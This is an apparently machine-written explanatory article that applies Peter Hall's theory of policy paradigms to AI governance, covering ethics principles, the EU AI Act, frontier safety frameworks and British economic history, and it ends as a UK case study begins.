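# How and when paradigm shifts happen in AI safety governance thinking

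## Policy paradigms and the main approaches to governing AI

AI governance is the laws, standards, company rules and informal norms through which governments and firms try to control how people develop and use artificial intelligence. In the late 2010s it consisted mostly of non-binding statements of ethical principles such as fairness and transparency. The European Union then wrote binding rules that are stricter for uses with higher estimated risk. From 2023 the companies that build the most capable models published their own safety frameworks. In 2025 the United States and the EU both began to give more weight to competitiveness, and in 2026 government checks on the release of new models began.

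Some of these steps changed only the tools of policy, while others may have changed the ideas behind them. Political scientists have a theory for telling the two apart. In *Policy Paradigms, Social Learning, and the State*, Hall (1993) argued that policymakers usually work within a shared framework of ideas about what the problem is, which goals matter and which kinds of tool are acceptable. He called this framework a policy paradigm, by analogy with the scientific paradigms of Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science. It is part of the vocabulary that officials use every day, and they take so much of it for granted that they rarely examine it as a whole. For example, an official who thinks about AI in terms of "high-risk uses" will look at products in the settings where they are used, and may find it odd to regulate a model that has no particular use yet.

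Hall divided policies into goals, the instruments that serve them, and the settings of those instruments. In his example, the goal is to relieve poverty in old age, the instrument is a pension, and the setting is the level of the benefit.

A first-order change alters only the settings, as when a government raises the benefit. A second-order change also alters the instrument but keeps the ranking of goals. Hall's example doesn't include one, but a government might replace the pension with housing subsidies, still to relieve poverty. A third-order change, which is what "paradigm shift" means here, alters the settings, the instruments and the ranking of goals together. The same government might decide that keeping older people in work matters more than relieving their poverty, and redesign its programmes accordingly. The old goal can remain after a paradigm shift, but with a lower priority.

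The order of a change does not measure how much it matters to the people it affects. For example, a government that halves the pension makes a first-order change, even though the cut is very painful for pensioners.

In July 2026, the EU amended the AI Act, its main law on AI. The amendment postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for systems that form part of a product, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, Slovenia's regulator, AKOS, described the risk-based approach as unchanged and the new deadlines as the main point. A later deadline changes the setting of an existing policy tool, so this part of the amendment looks like a first-order change. That is an interpretation, since neither body uses Hall's terms. Someone who sees the delay as a sign that competitiveness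 now outranks safety would classify it differently.

Hall did not expect every policy field to have a full paradigm. He thought paradigms were most likely where policy involves technical questions and specialised knowledge, and strongest where experts or long-serving administrators run it. In other fields, ideas are more loosely connected and change more often. AI governance is technical, but its administrators have had little time to become established. EU countries had until August 2025 to name the authorities that would enforce the AI Act, and by March 2026 the official list of national contact points covered eight of the 27 (Marcelin, 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*). It is therefore safer to call the main bodies of thought about AI "approaches" until there is evidence that one of them works as a paradigm.

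### Three approaches

Ethics principles came first. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 documents setting out such principles, 88% of them from after 2016. Companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. Most of the drafters saw the problem as the risk that AI systems might discriminate, invade privacy, cause harm or make decisions that nobody could explain or answer for. Transparency appeared in 73 of the documents and fairness in 68. No principle appeared in all 84, and the drafters differed over what the principles meant and how to put them into practice. The principles concern how the people who build and use AI ought to behave. Usually the organisation that adopts them also judges whether it has kept them, and 24 of the 84 documents addressed only people within the issuer's own sphere, such as its members or employees. An organisation that breaks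 its principles may suffer embarrassment but faces no legal penalty. Most such guidelines are soft law, without binding force or adequate means of enforcement. *AI Ethics and Ordoliberalism 2.0* (2023) connects this weakness with the worry that companies use them for show.

Risk-based regulation is older than AI policy. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, traces its popularity to Britain in the 1990s, where policymakers thought too many rules were burdening industry and wanted regulators to concentrate on the worst dangers. The EU's AI Act covers harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, and defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Its rules mostly govern uses of AI. According to *Risk levels*, a guide from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, spam filters carry almost no duties, chatbots must tell users they are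 machines, credit scoring counts as high-risk, and social scoring is illegal. Most providers of high-risk systems will certify their own compliance, according to *Regulatory Markets* (2026), by the legal scholar Hadfield and Clark of the AI developer Anthropic. Independent bodies assess some products, such as medical devices, before sale, and national authorities check systems once they are on the market. The European Commission alone supervises general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and go into many products. Under *Chapter XII* of the Act, a company that engages in a prohibited practice risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For most other breaches the ceiling is €15 million or 3%.

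Frontier safety frameworks focus on the model itself, before anyone has chosen a use for it. In such a document, a developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards each one requires. The aim is to prevent severe harm from frontier models, which are those at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. The frameworks most often cover help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, or the automation of AI research. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and by December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities and had introduced the concept. Anthropic (2026) describes its original framework as a set of if-then commitments, under which the company would bring in stricter safeguards if a model exceeded a certain capability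 level. The developer runs the tests and judges the results, in some cases with outside reviewers. If its safeguards fall short, it is supposed to hold back. Nine of the twelve frameworks contained conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development. At first no regulator enforced these commitments. Companies could also rewrite them, as Anthropic did in February 2026. California law now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

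| | Ethics principles | Risk-based regulation | Frontier safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem | Unfair, opaque or unaccountable AI | Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights | Severe harm from a model's dangerous capabilities |
| What the rules govern | Conduct of developers and users | Mainly the use of a system | The model |
| Who judges compliance | Usually the organisation itself | Providers and independent bodies before sale, public authorities afterwards | The developer, sometimes with outside reviewers |
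| What happens on failure | Criticism, but no legal penalty | Bans and fines | The developer is supposed to halt; some laws now add legal duties |

Hadfield and Clark argue that the EU, British and American approaches are more alike than their differences in legal force suggest, because nearly all of them leave companies to identify and manage the risks of their own products. Frontier safety frameworks do the same. Much therefore depends on who can overrule a company's judgement and whether doing so has any consequences.

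Older approaches also survived when new ones appeared. The Bundesnetzagentur still recommends that providers of minimal-risk systems follow principles such as fairness and transparency, so the ethics approach persists in the part of the market that the AI Act mostly does not regulate. The Act also has special duties for the most capable general-purpose models, which look more like a frontier safety framework than a rule about uses. The appearance of a new kind of document by itself is therefore weak evidence of a paradigm shift.

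### Expert opinion, official statements and binding policy

People who say that "thinking has changed" on AI may mean that experts' beliefs, officials' language or the binding rules have changed. Papers and forecasts are evidence of what experts believe, and speeches, strategies and summit declarations are evidence of how officials talk. Only statutes, regulations and enforceable orders count as binding policy, and even these may have no effect until years after their adoption.

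In Hall's British case, political rhetoric, policy and expert opinion changed years apart. The prime minister told his party in 1976 that governments could no longer spend their way out of recession. The sharpest break in policy came after the 1979 election, when most British economists were still Keynesians.

Something similar happened early in AI policy. In 2021 Gutierrez and Marchant, who had counted 634 soft-law programmes on AI, predicted that soft law would remain the dominant form of governance for the foreseeable future. In April of that year the European Commission proposed the AI Act. Here officials moved ahead of at least some experts, but binding policy took much longer. The Act entered into force in August 2024, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). The Commission could enforce the rules for general-purpose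 models only from 2 August 2026, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), and the high-risk rules have yet to take effect.

What companies promise can also differ from what they do. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frontier safety frameworks, and four more joined later. In December 2025, METR still counted only twelve companies with published frameworks. A framework that a company adopts voluntarily is company policy. It is evidence of what the developer believes, or wants others to think it believes, and it becomes part of binding policy only where a law requires it.

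Governments within one country can also move in opposite directions. In January 2025 the Trump administration rescinded a 2023 executive order that had required developers to notify the federal government when they trained the largest models. In the same year, California enacted Senate Bill 53, the law on frontier frameworks. The claim that "American policy" shifted in 2025 is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies which government.

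### Timeline, 2016 to 2026

Most of the dates below up to mid-2025 come from Hadfield and Clark, and the date of the EU ethics guidelines comes from *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World* (2022).

| Date | Turning point |
|---|---|
| 2016 | The EU adopts the General Data Protection Regulation, which includes rules on automated decisions |
| 2018 | Google, SAP and other companies publish AI principles |
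| 2019 | An expert group appointed by the European Commission publishes *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* |
| 2019 | The US president orders federal agencies to support American leadership in AI |
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the AI Act |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| March 2023 | The UK government chooses to rely on existing regulators and voluntary guidance |
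| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes the first frontier safety framework |
| October 2023 | A US executive order introduces reporting duties for developers of the largest models |
| Late 2023 | The UK government creates the AI Safety Institute |
| May 2024 | Sixteen companies agree in Seoul to publish frontier safety frameworks |
| August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| January 2025 | The Trump administration rescinds the 2023 executive order |
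| February 2025 | The EU's bans on unacceptable uses of AI begin to apply |
| July 2025 | The White House publishes *America's AI Action Plan* |
| 2025 | California passes Senate Bill 53 |
| November 2025 | The European Commission proposes the "digital omnibus", a set of amendments to the AI Act |
| February 2026 | Anthropic rewrites its framework and adds non-binding public goals |
| 2026 | Government checks on the release of frontier models begin |
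| July 2026 | The digital omnibus enters into force and postpones the high-risk rules |
| August 2026 | The European Commission begins to enforce the rules for general-purpose models |
| December 2026 | An EU ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images begins to apply |

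## How one policy paradigm replaces another

Hall took his account of how paradigms change from Kuhn's work on the history of science. Kuhn observed that scientists spend most of their time on "normal science", solving puzzles without questioning the paradigm they work in. Results accumulate that the paradigm cannot explain, and eventually scientists turn to a different one. Hall expected governments to behave similarly. First- and second-order changes are normal policymaking, and a third-order change is the counterpart of a scientific revolution.

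Hall also borrowed the idea that rival paradigms are incommensurable, meaning that no common standard fully measures both. Each has its own account of how the world works, so people on different sides may disagree even about which data would settle the argument. For example, when prices rise, one economist may look at wage claims and another at the amount of money in circulation. Experts then cannot settle the matter themselves, and politicians have to decide which experts to believe. The outcome depends partly on the arguments and partly on who holds which posts, what resources each side has, and outside events that strengthen one side.

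Hall calls the whole process social learning, meaning a deliberate attempt to adjust policy in response to experience and new information. Governments can learn the wrong lessons, so a paradigm shift is not necessarily an improvement.

### The sequence

The process begins with anomalies, which are developments that the ruling paradigm can neither predict nor explain in its own terms. A bad year is not an anomaly if the paradigm already explains why bad years happen. Officials usually respond by trying new settings and tools, and by stretching the paradigm with ad hoc additions that cover the anomaly but make the paradigm somewhat less coherent.

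If the experiments fail, people begin to doubt the officials as well as the policy, and the "locus of authority" may move. Hall uses this term for the people or bodies whose judgement on a policy question others treat as decisive. A finance ministry might lose that position to the prime minister or the central bank. Supporters of rival paradigms then compete openly until one side wins control of policy and rebuilds the government's routines around its ideas.

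The table sets out the steps. The last column is partly inference and partly based on Oliver and Pemberton's *Learning and Change in Twentieth-Century British Economic Policy*, which applies the model to about seventy years of history.

| Step | What it takes in | What it produces | Where it can stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomalies | Events that the paradigm cannot predict or explain | Wrong forecasts and doubts | Officials find a familiar explanation, or the events stop |
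| Stretching and experiment | Doubts about existing tools | New settings and tools, and a less coherent paradigm | The experiments work well enough |
| Policy failure | Experiments that do not work | Lost credibility for the paradigm and its advocates | People blame bad luck or poor execution |
| Shift in the locus of authority | Discredited officials and conflicting advice | New people whose judgement counts | The same people keep control of the evidence |
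| Open contest | Rival paradigms with political backers | A winner, in Hall's case through an election | Nobody has a worked-out alternative, or opponents block it |
| Institutionalisation | Winners in office | New staff, routines and vocabulary | The winners lose office, or officials carry on as before |

Oliver and Pemberton describe two periods in which the process stalled. In the Depression of the 1930s, British policymakers still believed in balanced budgets, free trade and the gold standard, which tied the value of the currency to gold. The government left the gold standard in 1931 and relied on low interest rates, and the economy recovered between 1932 and 1937. This steadied the old paradigm for a while. Output fell by 10% in 1937–38. By the end of the decade the Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, had adopted some of the tools of the economist John Maynard Keynes, who wanted governments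 to keep employment high by managing total demand. But it still preferred monetary policy to changes in taxes and spending, and remained committed to balanced budgets.

The 1960s attempt at change got further. By 1960 both major parties wanted policies for faster growth, and in 1962 the government adopted a target of 4% a year, with a new national planning council to help reach it. Both goals and tools had changed, so this looks like a third-order change by Hall's definitions. But the unions largely kept wages out of the planning, employers and craft unions prevented an overhaul of industrial training, and no crisis forced them to give way. In 1966 the government dropped the growth target to defend the pound. The planning council was supposed to transform the existing paradigm, but it survived only as an addition to it.

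Oliver and Pemberton distinguish third-order learning, in which policymakers adopt new ideas, from third-order change, in which institutions put those ideas into practice. Ministers in the 1960s adopted new ideas that institutions did not put into practice.

### From Keynesian to monetarist policy in Britain

After the Second World War, British economic policy followed a version of Keynes's ideas. Keynesians saw the private economy as unstable and thought the government should steady it by adjusting taxes and spending. Unemployment was their main concern. Monetarists, who followed the American economist Milton Friedman, saw the private economy as stable and government adjustments as an obstacle. They blamed inflation on excessive growth in the money supply. They thought unemployment would settle at a "natural rate" that depended on the labour market, so governments could not eliminate it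 by spending more.

Keynesian policy had long relied on the Phillips curve, in which inflation tends to fall when unemployment rises. Unemployment had not exceeded 2.5% since the war, but by early 1972 it had reached 3.8%, according to Oliver and Pemberton. Edward Heath's Conservative government responded in the usual way, with tax cuts and plans for more spending. Inflation and unemployment then rose together. Rising commodity prices in 1973 and a quadrupling of the oil price in 1973–74 made matters worse.

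Hall also lists several failures of forecasting and policy. In 1973 the government seriously underestimated inflation and made pay agreements linked to the cost of living, which pushed inflation higher. In March 1974 the Treasury endorsed higher taxes on companies because it had misread the effect of higher oil prices, and by the autumn it had to offset them with emergency relief. In 1974–75 public spending apparently rose by £4.9 billion more than published plans and announced changes could account for.

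The most prominent case of stretching was incomes policy, which British governments used in 1972–73 and again in 1975–77 to try to hold down wage and price rises. Much of the appeal of Keynesian policy had been that a government could manage the economy as a whole without intervening in individual firms or workers' pay, and incomes policies gave that up. They also led to years of complicated negotiation with the unions, which weakened the authority of ministers and of Keynesian ideas. After miners took industrial action over a pay claim above the legal limit, Heath put industry on a three-day week, called an election and lost office.

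In the spring of 1976 the Labour government tried to lower the pound slightly and set off a run on it. It ended up borrowing from the International Monetary Fund, cutting spending severely and adopting targets for the growth of the money supply. Hall calls the Labour ministers "unbelieving monetarists" because they still held themselves responsible for unemployment and still believed in incomes policies. He therefore disagrees with some analysts who date British monetarism from the adoption of the targets. According to Oliver and Pemberton, the chancellor, Denis Healey, later acknowledged that he had introduced the targets for political purposes. The same tool can evidently belong to either paradigm, depending on its users' goals.

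Meanwhile the Treasury was losing its near-monopoly on economic judgement. Hall writes that distrustful MPs forced the government to release details of the secret computer model behind its forecasts. The model was not entirely secret, since its manual had been in the House of Commons library since December 1974, according to Hansard (1975), the record of parliamentary debates. The 1975 Industry Act went much further. An amendment named after the MP Jeremy Bray obliged the Treasury to publish computer-based forecasts (Treasury, *Industry Bill*, 1979). It also required the Treasury to maintain a model for making them, as Lawson (1979), then a Treasury minister, noted. In October 1976 the Treasury announced that commercial computer bureaux would offer the model to the public (Hansard, 1976).

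The amendment had passed largely on Conservative votes against the Labour government, according to the Treasury's *Industry Act Amendments* (1979). Within months of taking office in 1979, the Conservative chancellor asked officials whether Parliament could repeal it, which suggests the party valued outside scrutiny less in government than it had in opposition.

The release of the model contributed to a growing market in economic ideas outside government. New research institutes opened, financial firms enlarged their research departments, and newspapers published more sophisticated commentary. In 1977, the prime minister overruled the Treasury in favour of the Bank of England on several important issues. The chancellor had lost so much faith in his officials that an unusual number of them left.

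Monetarism was the best-developed alternative, but a group of Cambridge economists offered another. They argued in their *Economic Policy Review* that only some form of import restriction could improve the trade balance and keep unemployment below one million. The group lost credibility when some of its central predictions failed in 1975–76. Monetarism also suited Margaret Thatcher and her allies politically. They wanted arguments to use against the leaders of their own party and then against Labour, and monetarism gave them new ones for goals the Conservative right already favoured, such as lower public spending and weaker unions.

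Labour's incomes policy collapsed in the winter before the 1979 election. Hall thinks failures like this probably did more to elect Thatcher than the appeal of monetarism. Once in office, she filled the cabinet's main economic committees with supporters, appointed an outside monetarist as the Treasury's chief economic adviser and promoted sympathetic civil servants. Control of inflation replaced low unemployment as the leading goal, and monetary policy replaced taxing and spending as the main tool. Hall judges that the routines of the Treasury and the Bank of England had shifted decisively by 1982.

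Oliver and Pemberton doubt that either institution ever really converted to monetarism. The Bank successfully resisted a plan to control the monetary base, which committed monetarists considered essential, and the government kept missing its money supply targets. By 1985 the government had all but abandoned strict targets, but the Conservatives kept the new ranking of goals and did not go back to wage controls or to using public spending to reduce unemployment.

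### Expert opinion, small changes and Heath's reversal

Hall found that politicians such as Thatcher and Keith Joseph, along with influential journalists, led the change to monetarism and practically forced it on the civil service. Most British economists, including those in government, were still Keynesian in 1979, so the politicians were not simply following a change in expert opinion. They sided with a minority of experts, though monetarism had substantial support among American economists.

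The smaller changes of the 1970s did not add up to the large one either. In 1971 officials at the Bank replaced limits on lending with a system that relied mainly on interest rates. In 1976 Treasury officials introduced "cash limits", which fixed departments' budgets in pounds instead of volumes of goods and services. Officials designed both of these second-order changes with little outside involvement, because they were unhappy with the existing tools. The shift after 1979 came through politicians, the press and an election.

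Hall's comparison of Heath and Thatcher suggests why Thatcher's change of policy lasted. Both won elections on promises to lower inflation, cut taxes and reduce the role of the state, then faced a recession and heavy pressure to spend. Heath reversed course, while Thatcher held to her policy. Hall argues that Heath had no alternative economic theory behind his programme, so when unemployment rose he fell back on Keynesian ideas, which called for more spending, whereas Thatcher had a worked-out theory that she could use to explain why she should refuse.

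Two governments are a small sample, and Hall acknowledges that Thatcher had also learned from Heath's experience. But her own record is some further evidence. She resisted pressure to stimulate the economy in 1980–81 and gave in to it in 1986–87, after monetarism had lost much of its coherence.

### Disputes over the model

In *Paradigms and Paradox*, the political economist Blyth (2013) argued that Hall relies on two accounts of learning that cannot both be true. In the "Bayesian" account, named after the statistical rule for updating beliefs on new evidence, policy errors accumulate and policymakers revise the settings, then the instruments and finally the goals. In the "constructivist" account, people have to persuade one another that an event is a failure, and decide what has failed. A blog summary, emptywheel's *Paradigm Change Through Authority and Arguments about Truth*, gives the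 1970s as Blyth's example. Within the Keynesian paradigm, the decade did not refute Keynesian policy, but monetarists gained control of the story and presented the decade as a refutation. Blyth also takes the 2008 financial crisis as support for the constructivist account, because it should have produced a third-order change and did not.

In *The Politics of Policy Anomalies*, Wilder and Howlett (2013) make a related criticism. Hall largely assumes that officials will recognise an anomaly, but Wilder and Howlett think that people fight over what counts as one, and that influential officials can adjust awkward observations to fit the policies they prefer.

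Hall's 1993 article contains a partial reply. He argued that governments "puzzle" over problems and struggle for power at the same time, since politicians win office partly by offering new solutions. In *Brother, Can You Paradigm?*, a commentary in the same journal issue as Blyth's article, Hall (2013) wrote that a paradigm shift on the largest scale needs a motivation, a means and a motor. In the 1980s the motivation was the economic failure of the previous decade, and the means was monetarist doctrine. The motor was at first the authorities' desperation to control inflation, together with conservative politicians' desire to curb social spending and union power. A crisis could therefore supply the motivation but change little without the means or the motor. Hall also said that new paradigms take time, which may be true but is hard to test without specifying how much.

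The British record gives some support to both of Blyth's accounts. Failed predictions badly damaged the Cambridge group, so evidence mattered. But the Thatcher government missed its own targets year after year, and its broader programme survived. It seems that failures can discredit a paradigm, but that the damage depends a good deal on who is in a position to judge them.

Incommensurability has also drawn criticism. Policymakers often combine paradigms, which would be difficult if paradigms had no common measure. The Treasury of the late 1930s, for example, used Keynesian tools for older purposes. Wilder and Howlett compare policymakers to people who patch things together from whatever is at hand and accept some contradictions if the result is politically workable. *The advantage of paradigmatic contestation in shaping and selling public policies* cites work in which a mix of paradigms makes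 policy more stable, because it contains disagreements and leaves room for new solutions. If so, stretching does not always weaken a paradigm.

Hall could answer that he only called paradigms "never fully commensurable", and that his idea of stretching already allows for borrowed parts. That seems right, although it makes the theory harder to apply. Wilder and Howlett acknowledge that once paradigms can overlap, it is less clear what a paradigm is. Anyone who claims that one paradigm has replaced another therefore needs to show which goals take priority when they conflict.

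Hall's claim that authority tends to shift before the paradigm does is less secure. In the 1940s Keynesian policy won without a contest between parties. The decisive arguments took place inside the government, and Oliver and Pemberton doubt they would have succeeded without the war. But the war also brought Keynes and several of his followers into government as advisers, which could be called a shift in authority without an election. The case therefore counts more clearly against the need for a public contest than against the need for new authorities. Wilder and Howlett point to other studies in which paradigms changed from within, without new decision-makers taking over.

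Values can also start the process. *Authority Contests, Power and Policy Paradigm Change*, a study of grain marketing in western Canada, describes a values-driven route in addition to Hall's, which starts with anomalies. The governments involved had to settle whose ideas should count and through which procedures, and they did so differently.

Scholars also disagree about the role of shocks. Oliver and Pemberton conclude that a well-established paradigm falls only after a shock strong enough to destroy confidence that officials can repair it. Pemberton later found, in *Why Waste a Good Crisis?*, that both the Keynesian and the monetarist shifts took many years and several shocks. One shock is therefore unlikely to be enough to replace a paradigm.

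### Multiple streams and gradual change

Other theories explain policy change without anomalies or failed paradigms. In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon proposed what became known as the multiple streams theory. He argued that problems, proposals and political conditions develop largely independently. Advocates often have a solution ready and wait for a problem to attach it to. A sudden, visible event that draws attention to a problem, called a focusing event, can open a short "policy window" in which they may succeed.

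The cash limits of 1976 fit this description well. Treasury officials had devised the system before Labour took office, and they presented it to the chancellor when a suitable problem arose. Hall noted the resemblance to the "garbage can" theory of decision-making, on which Kingdon built. Kingdon's theory is better than Hall's at explaining why a policy changed in a particular month. But a change of any order can pass through a policy window, so a burst of legislation after a disaster is only weak evidence of a paradigm shift.

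Theories of gradual change challenge Hall's finding that small changes do not add up to a large one. Governments can add new rules to old ones, which political scientists call layering, as Britain did when it added a planning council to otherwise unchanged institutions. They can turn an existing institution to a new purpose, which is conversion. They can also leave the rules alone while circumstances change the rules' effects, which is drift. For example, a pension that stays at the same cash amount during high inflation loses value, although nobody has voted to cut it.

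These terms help describe what happened, but Béland and Powell (2016), in *Continuity and Change in Social Policy*, warn that the terms often fail to explain why. Someone who classifies an episode as layering still has to explain why officials added a new rule instead of replacing the old one.

Large changes can also happen inside a paradigm. *Of paradigms and power* describes how British policymakers since 1990 have reinterpreted the dominant economic ideas to suit their priorities. Hall's finding about small changes comes from one policy field in one country over about twenty years. It is a good reason not to assume that amendments will add up to a paradigm shift, but it does not show that they never do.

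### Questions for AI episodes

Hall thought that many policy fields have only a loose web of ideas. Even a metaphor such as the "war on drugs" can shape what governments do, but officials without a coherent paradigm find it harder to resist outside pressure. Policy in such a field may change direction often without a paradigm shift, because there was no paradigm to replace. Hall's 2013 commentary also distinguishes the narrower paradigms of particular fields from those that define a whole era. A new paradigm for AI would not need to redefine the relationship between state and society the way monetarism did, though it might depend on wider ideas about markets and national power.

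Anyone who applies the model to a change in AI policy therefore has to answer several questions:

- What did the officials in charge take for granted beforehand, and was it coherent enough to count as a paradigm?
- Did events contradict those ideas, or were they harms that the existing approach already covered? A medical AI product that misreads scans would be bad news for the EU, but its rules already anticipate that kind of risk.
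- Did officials adjust settings and add tools, or did they also make additions that conflicted with the rest of the approach?
- When something failed, did people blame the approach itself, its execution or a particular company? Who gained from that explanation?
- Whose judgement was decisive before the change, and whose was decisive afterwards? It takes dates to establish whether authority moved before policy did.
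- Had anyone worked out an alternative in enough detail for a government to rely on it under pressure?
- Did the ranking of goals change in binding policy, and did the winners change staff and routines in ways that would outlast them?
- Would a short window of attention, or a series of small additions, explain the same events equally well?

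## How to tell a new paradigm from a new policy instrument

Someone who expects a paradigm shift in AI policy can usually find one, because there are so many strategies, speeches and laws to choose from. It helps to write down what would count as a shift before looking at the evidence. Hall compared British economic policy before and after each change but gave no step-by-step method for classifying a case. The procedure below adapts his three orders of change.

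### A coding procedure

The coder chooses a government, a policy field and two dates. For each date, the coder lists the policy goals ranked by priority, the instruments in use and their settings. Comparing the two lists shows which order of change took place.

Suppose a country makes developers report any training run that uses more than a certain amount of computing power. Raising that amount would be a first-order change. Replacing the reporting duty with a licence requirement, for the same reasons, would be a second-order change. The switch to licences would be a third-order change if the government had also come to rank national security above economic growth, and refused licences to profitable models for that reason.

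Goals are the hardest part to record. Almost every AI strategy promises both innovation and safety, so it is hard to tell from the strategy which one the government would give up. The best evidence is a decision the government made when the two conflicted.

| What to record | Evidence that counts | Evidence that is too weak alone | What would count against a claimed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals, in order of priority | Purpose clauses and duties in statutes; decisions in which goals conflicted | Speeches, strategies, the names of public bodies | The old goal still wins when the two conflict |
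| Instruments | Laws and orders in force; public bodies with staff and money | Manifestos, consultations, promised bills | The old instruments still decide most cases |
| Settings | Thresholds, deadlines, fines and budgets in force | Targets without legal or financial effect | The figures in force are the same |

A public body with no legal powers can be an instrument if it has the staff and money to act. The coder should record separately whether each instrument is binding, since a government can add several voluntary ones without obliging anyone to do anything.

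Goals, instruments and settings can each change or stay the same, which makes eight combinations. Hall's definitions cover three of them, and "no change" is a fourth. Two more are impossible in practice because a new instrument always brings new settings. In the remaining two, the ranking of goals changes while the instruments stay the same. These matter for AI because a minister can announce a new priority quickly but may need years to pass a law. Hall doesn't name these two combinations, so it seems best to record them as changes in goals alone, or as changes in stated priorities if the only evidence is what officials have said.

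Anyone who claims a third-order change should say in advance what would disprove it. The claim fails if, after the second date, the government still chose the old goal over the new one or still decided most cases with the old instruments. It is in doubt if the government went back to its old priorities under pressure, as Heath's did in 1972. Ideally, two people should code the same case separately, because their disagreements will show where the evidence is ambiguous.

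### Speeches, time windows and layers

The easiest mistake is to read speeches as policy. In 2019 the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, warned the United Nations about "pink-eyed terminators" from the future. His government then adopted a permissive approach to technology, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI regulation (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025). In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, argued that AI companies should not be "marking their own homework", but said in the same speech that Britain would not rush to regulate. A coder could use that speech to support opposite conclusions. Coders should still record speeches, but in a separate column from policy.

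Another mistake is to choose the dates after seeing the results. For example, the Bank of England switched from lending limits to interest rates in 1971. Lending then rose faster than expected, and the prime minister balked at the Bank's proposed interest rate increases. Hall writes that the money supply grew by 60% in 1972–73 and that in 1973 the authorities imposed a new set of quantitative controls, nicknamed the "corset". A coder who ends the study period in 1972 would find a new instrument, while one who ends it in 1974 would find that the government had largely gone back to the old kind. Coders can avoid this mistake by setting the dates by a fixed rule, such as every two years or every change of government, and checking whether moving them by a year changes the answer.

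Coders can also mistake an addition for a replacement, because a new institution gets most of the attention even when older regulators still do most of the work. Or they may miss an addition because they read only the main statute and don't notice that officials have added something with a different purpose on top of it. The list for the second date should therefore include every surviving instrument from the first, with a note of which one prevails when they conflict.

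### Baumgartner's test

All of this assumes that Hall's three orders are different kinds of change, produced by different processes. In *Ideas and Policy Change*, the political scientist Baumgartner (2013) suggested that a single process might produce all three. He and Bryan Jones had developed the theory of punctuated equilibrium, in which policy usually barely changes but occasionally changes a great deal.

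Baumgartner studied the sizes of annual changes in US federal spending. The manuscript of *Discrediting the Status Quo* (2012) reports almost 4,000 changes for about 60 narrow spending categories, just over 1,000 for 17 broad categories, and 197 for the federal budget as a whole. The first two sets cover 1947 to 2008, and the third uses spending figures going back to 1791.

The three distributions had a similar shape. In the narrow categories, the great majority of changes fell between a cut of 5% and a rise of 15%, but extreme changes were much more common than in a bell curve. The whole budget fell by more than half in three of the years and rose by more than 150% in five. Baumgartner reasoned that if the pattern is the same at every scale, each order of change may not need its own explanation. He proposed that the size of a change might depend on how badly events had discredited the existing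 policy, which could be a matter of degree.

This is a reasonable challenge to Hall, but the data are inconclusive. Baumgartner's three levels are broad and narrow categories of spending, while Hall's orders concern settings, instruments and goals. A war can double a budget without changing the government's goals, and a government can reverse its priorities without spending much. Baumgartner's levels also overlap, since the narrow categories add up to the broad ones. Different processes can produce distributions of similar shape.

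Researchers often summarise the shape with one number, kurtosis, which Segal and Baumgartner describe as an easy way to assess the whole pattern. The usual version is excess kurtosis:

**excess kurtosis = m₄ / (m₂)² − 3**

Each year's deviation is that year's change minus the average change. m₂ is the average of the squared deviations, and m₄ is the average of the deviations raised to the fourth power, which gives very large deviations much more weight. A bell curve has a ratio of 3, so subtracting 3 makes the result zero for a bell curve. A positive result usually means more extreme changes than a bell curve would have, and a negative one means fewer.

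Here are two invented series, which could be the percentage increases in a regulator's budget over nine years. The average is 5% in both.

| | Evenly spread | One large jump |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly increases (%) | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 13 |
| Sum of squared deviations | 60 | 72 |
| m₂ | 6.67 | 8 |
| Sum of fourth powers | 708 | 4,104 |
| m₄ | 78.67 | 456 |
| m₄ / (m₂)² | 1.77 | 7.125 |
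| **Excess kurtosis** | **−1.23** | **4.125** |

The measure separates the two series clearly, but it is very unstable with so few years. If one more of the 4s were a 13, the second series would have two large jumps, and its excess kurtosis would fall from 4.125 to about −0.2. If the last figure were 5 instead of 13, the excess kurtosis would still be 4.125, because the measure depends on the jump's size relative to the variation in the series, not on its absolute size.

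For *n* yearly changes, excess kurtosis also can't exceed *n* − 5 + 1/(*n* − 1). A government with ten annual changes in AI policy between 2016 and 2026 could reach 5.1 at most, and only if nine of them were identical. With four annual changes, the maximum is −0.67, so even the most abrupt shift would look less punctuated than a bell curve.

AI governance therefore has far too few years of data for a firm result. Budgets can be compared in dollars, but there is no agreed scale for comparing a statute, a voluntary promise and a renamed institute. Pooling many countries would add observations, but they would not be independent, because governments copy one another and react to the same events. Researchers also disagree about the measure, even where the data are good. Workman and Thomas (2024) report a debate over whether L-kurtosis, a variant of kurtosis that is less sensitive to single extreme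 values, captures what the theory describes. Segal and Baumgartner think their findings are consistent with punctuated equilibrium, but conclude that budget research should also look at gradual, longer-term change.

For now, case-by-case coding is the more useful method for AI. Baumgartner's work suggests also recording how far people had lost faith in the old policy. He proposes interviewing those who ran it and systematically analyzing documents. He also warns that discredited officials sometimes stay because nobody else can take over, and that their replacements may hold much the same views. A change of personnel is therefore weak evidence of a new paradigm.

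### British policy from 2022 to mid-2026

The United Kingdom is a good test case because its governments often announced new priorities. The case covers the period from July 2022, when the government published its first detailed paper on a "pro-innovation" approach to AI, to mid-2026.

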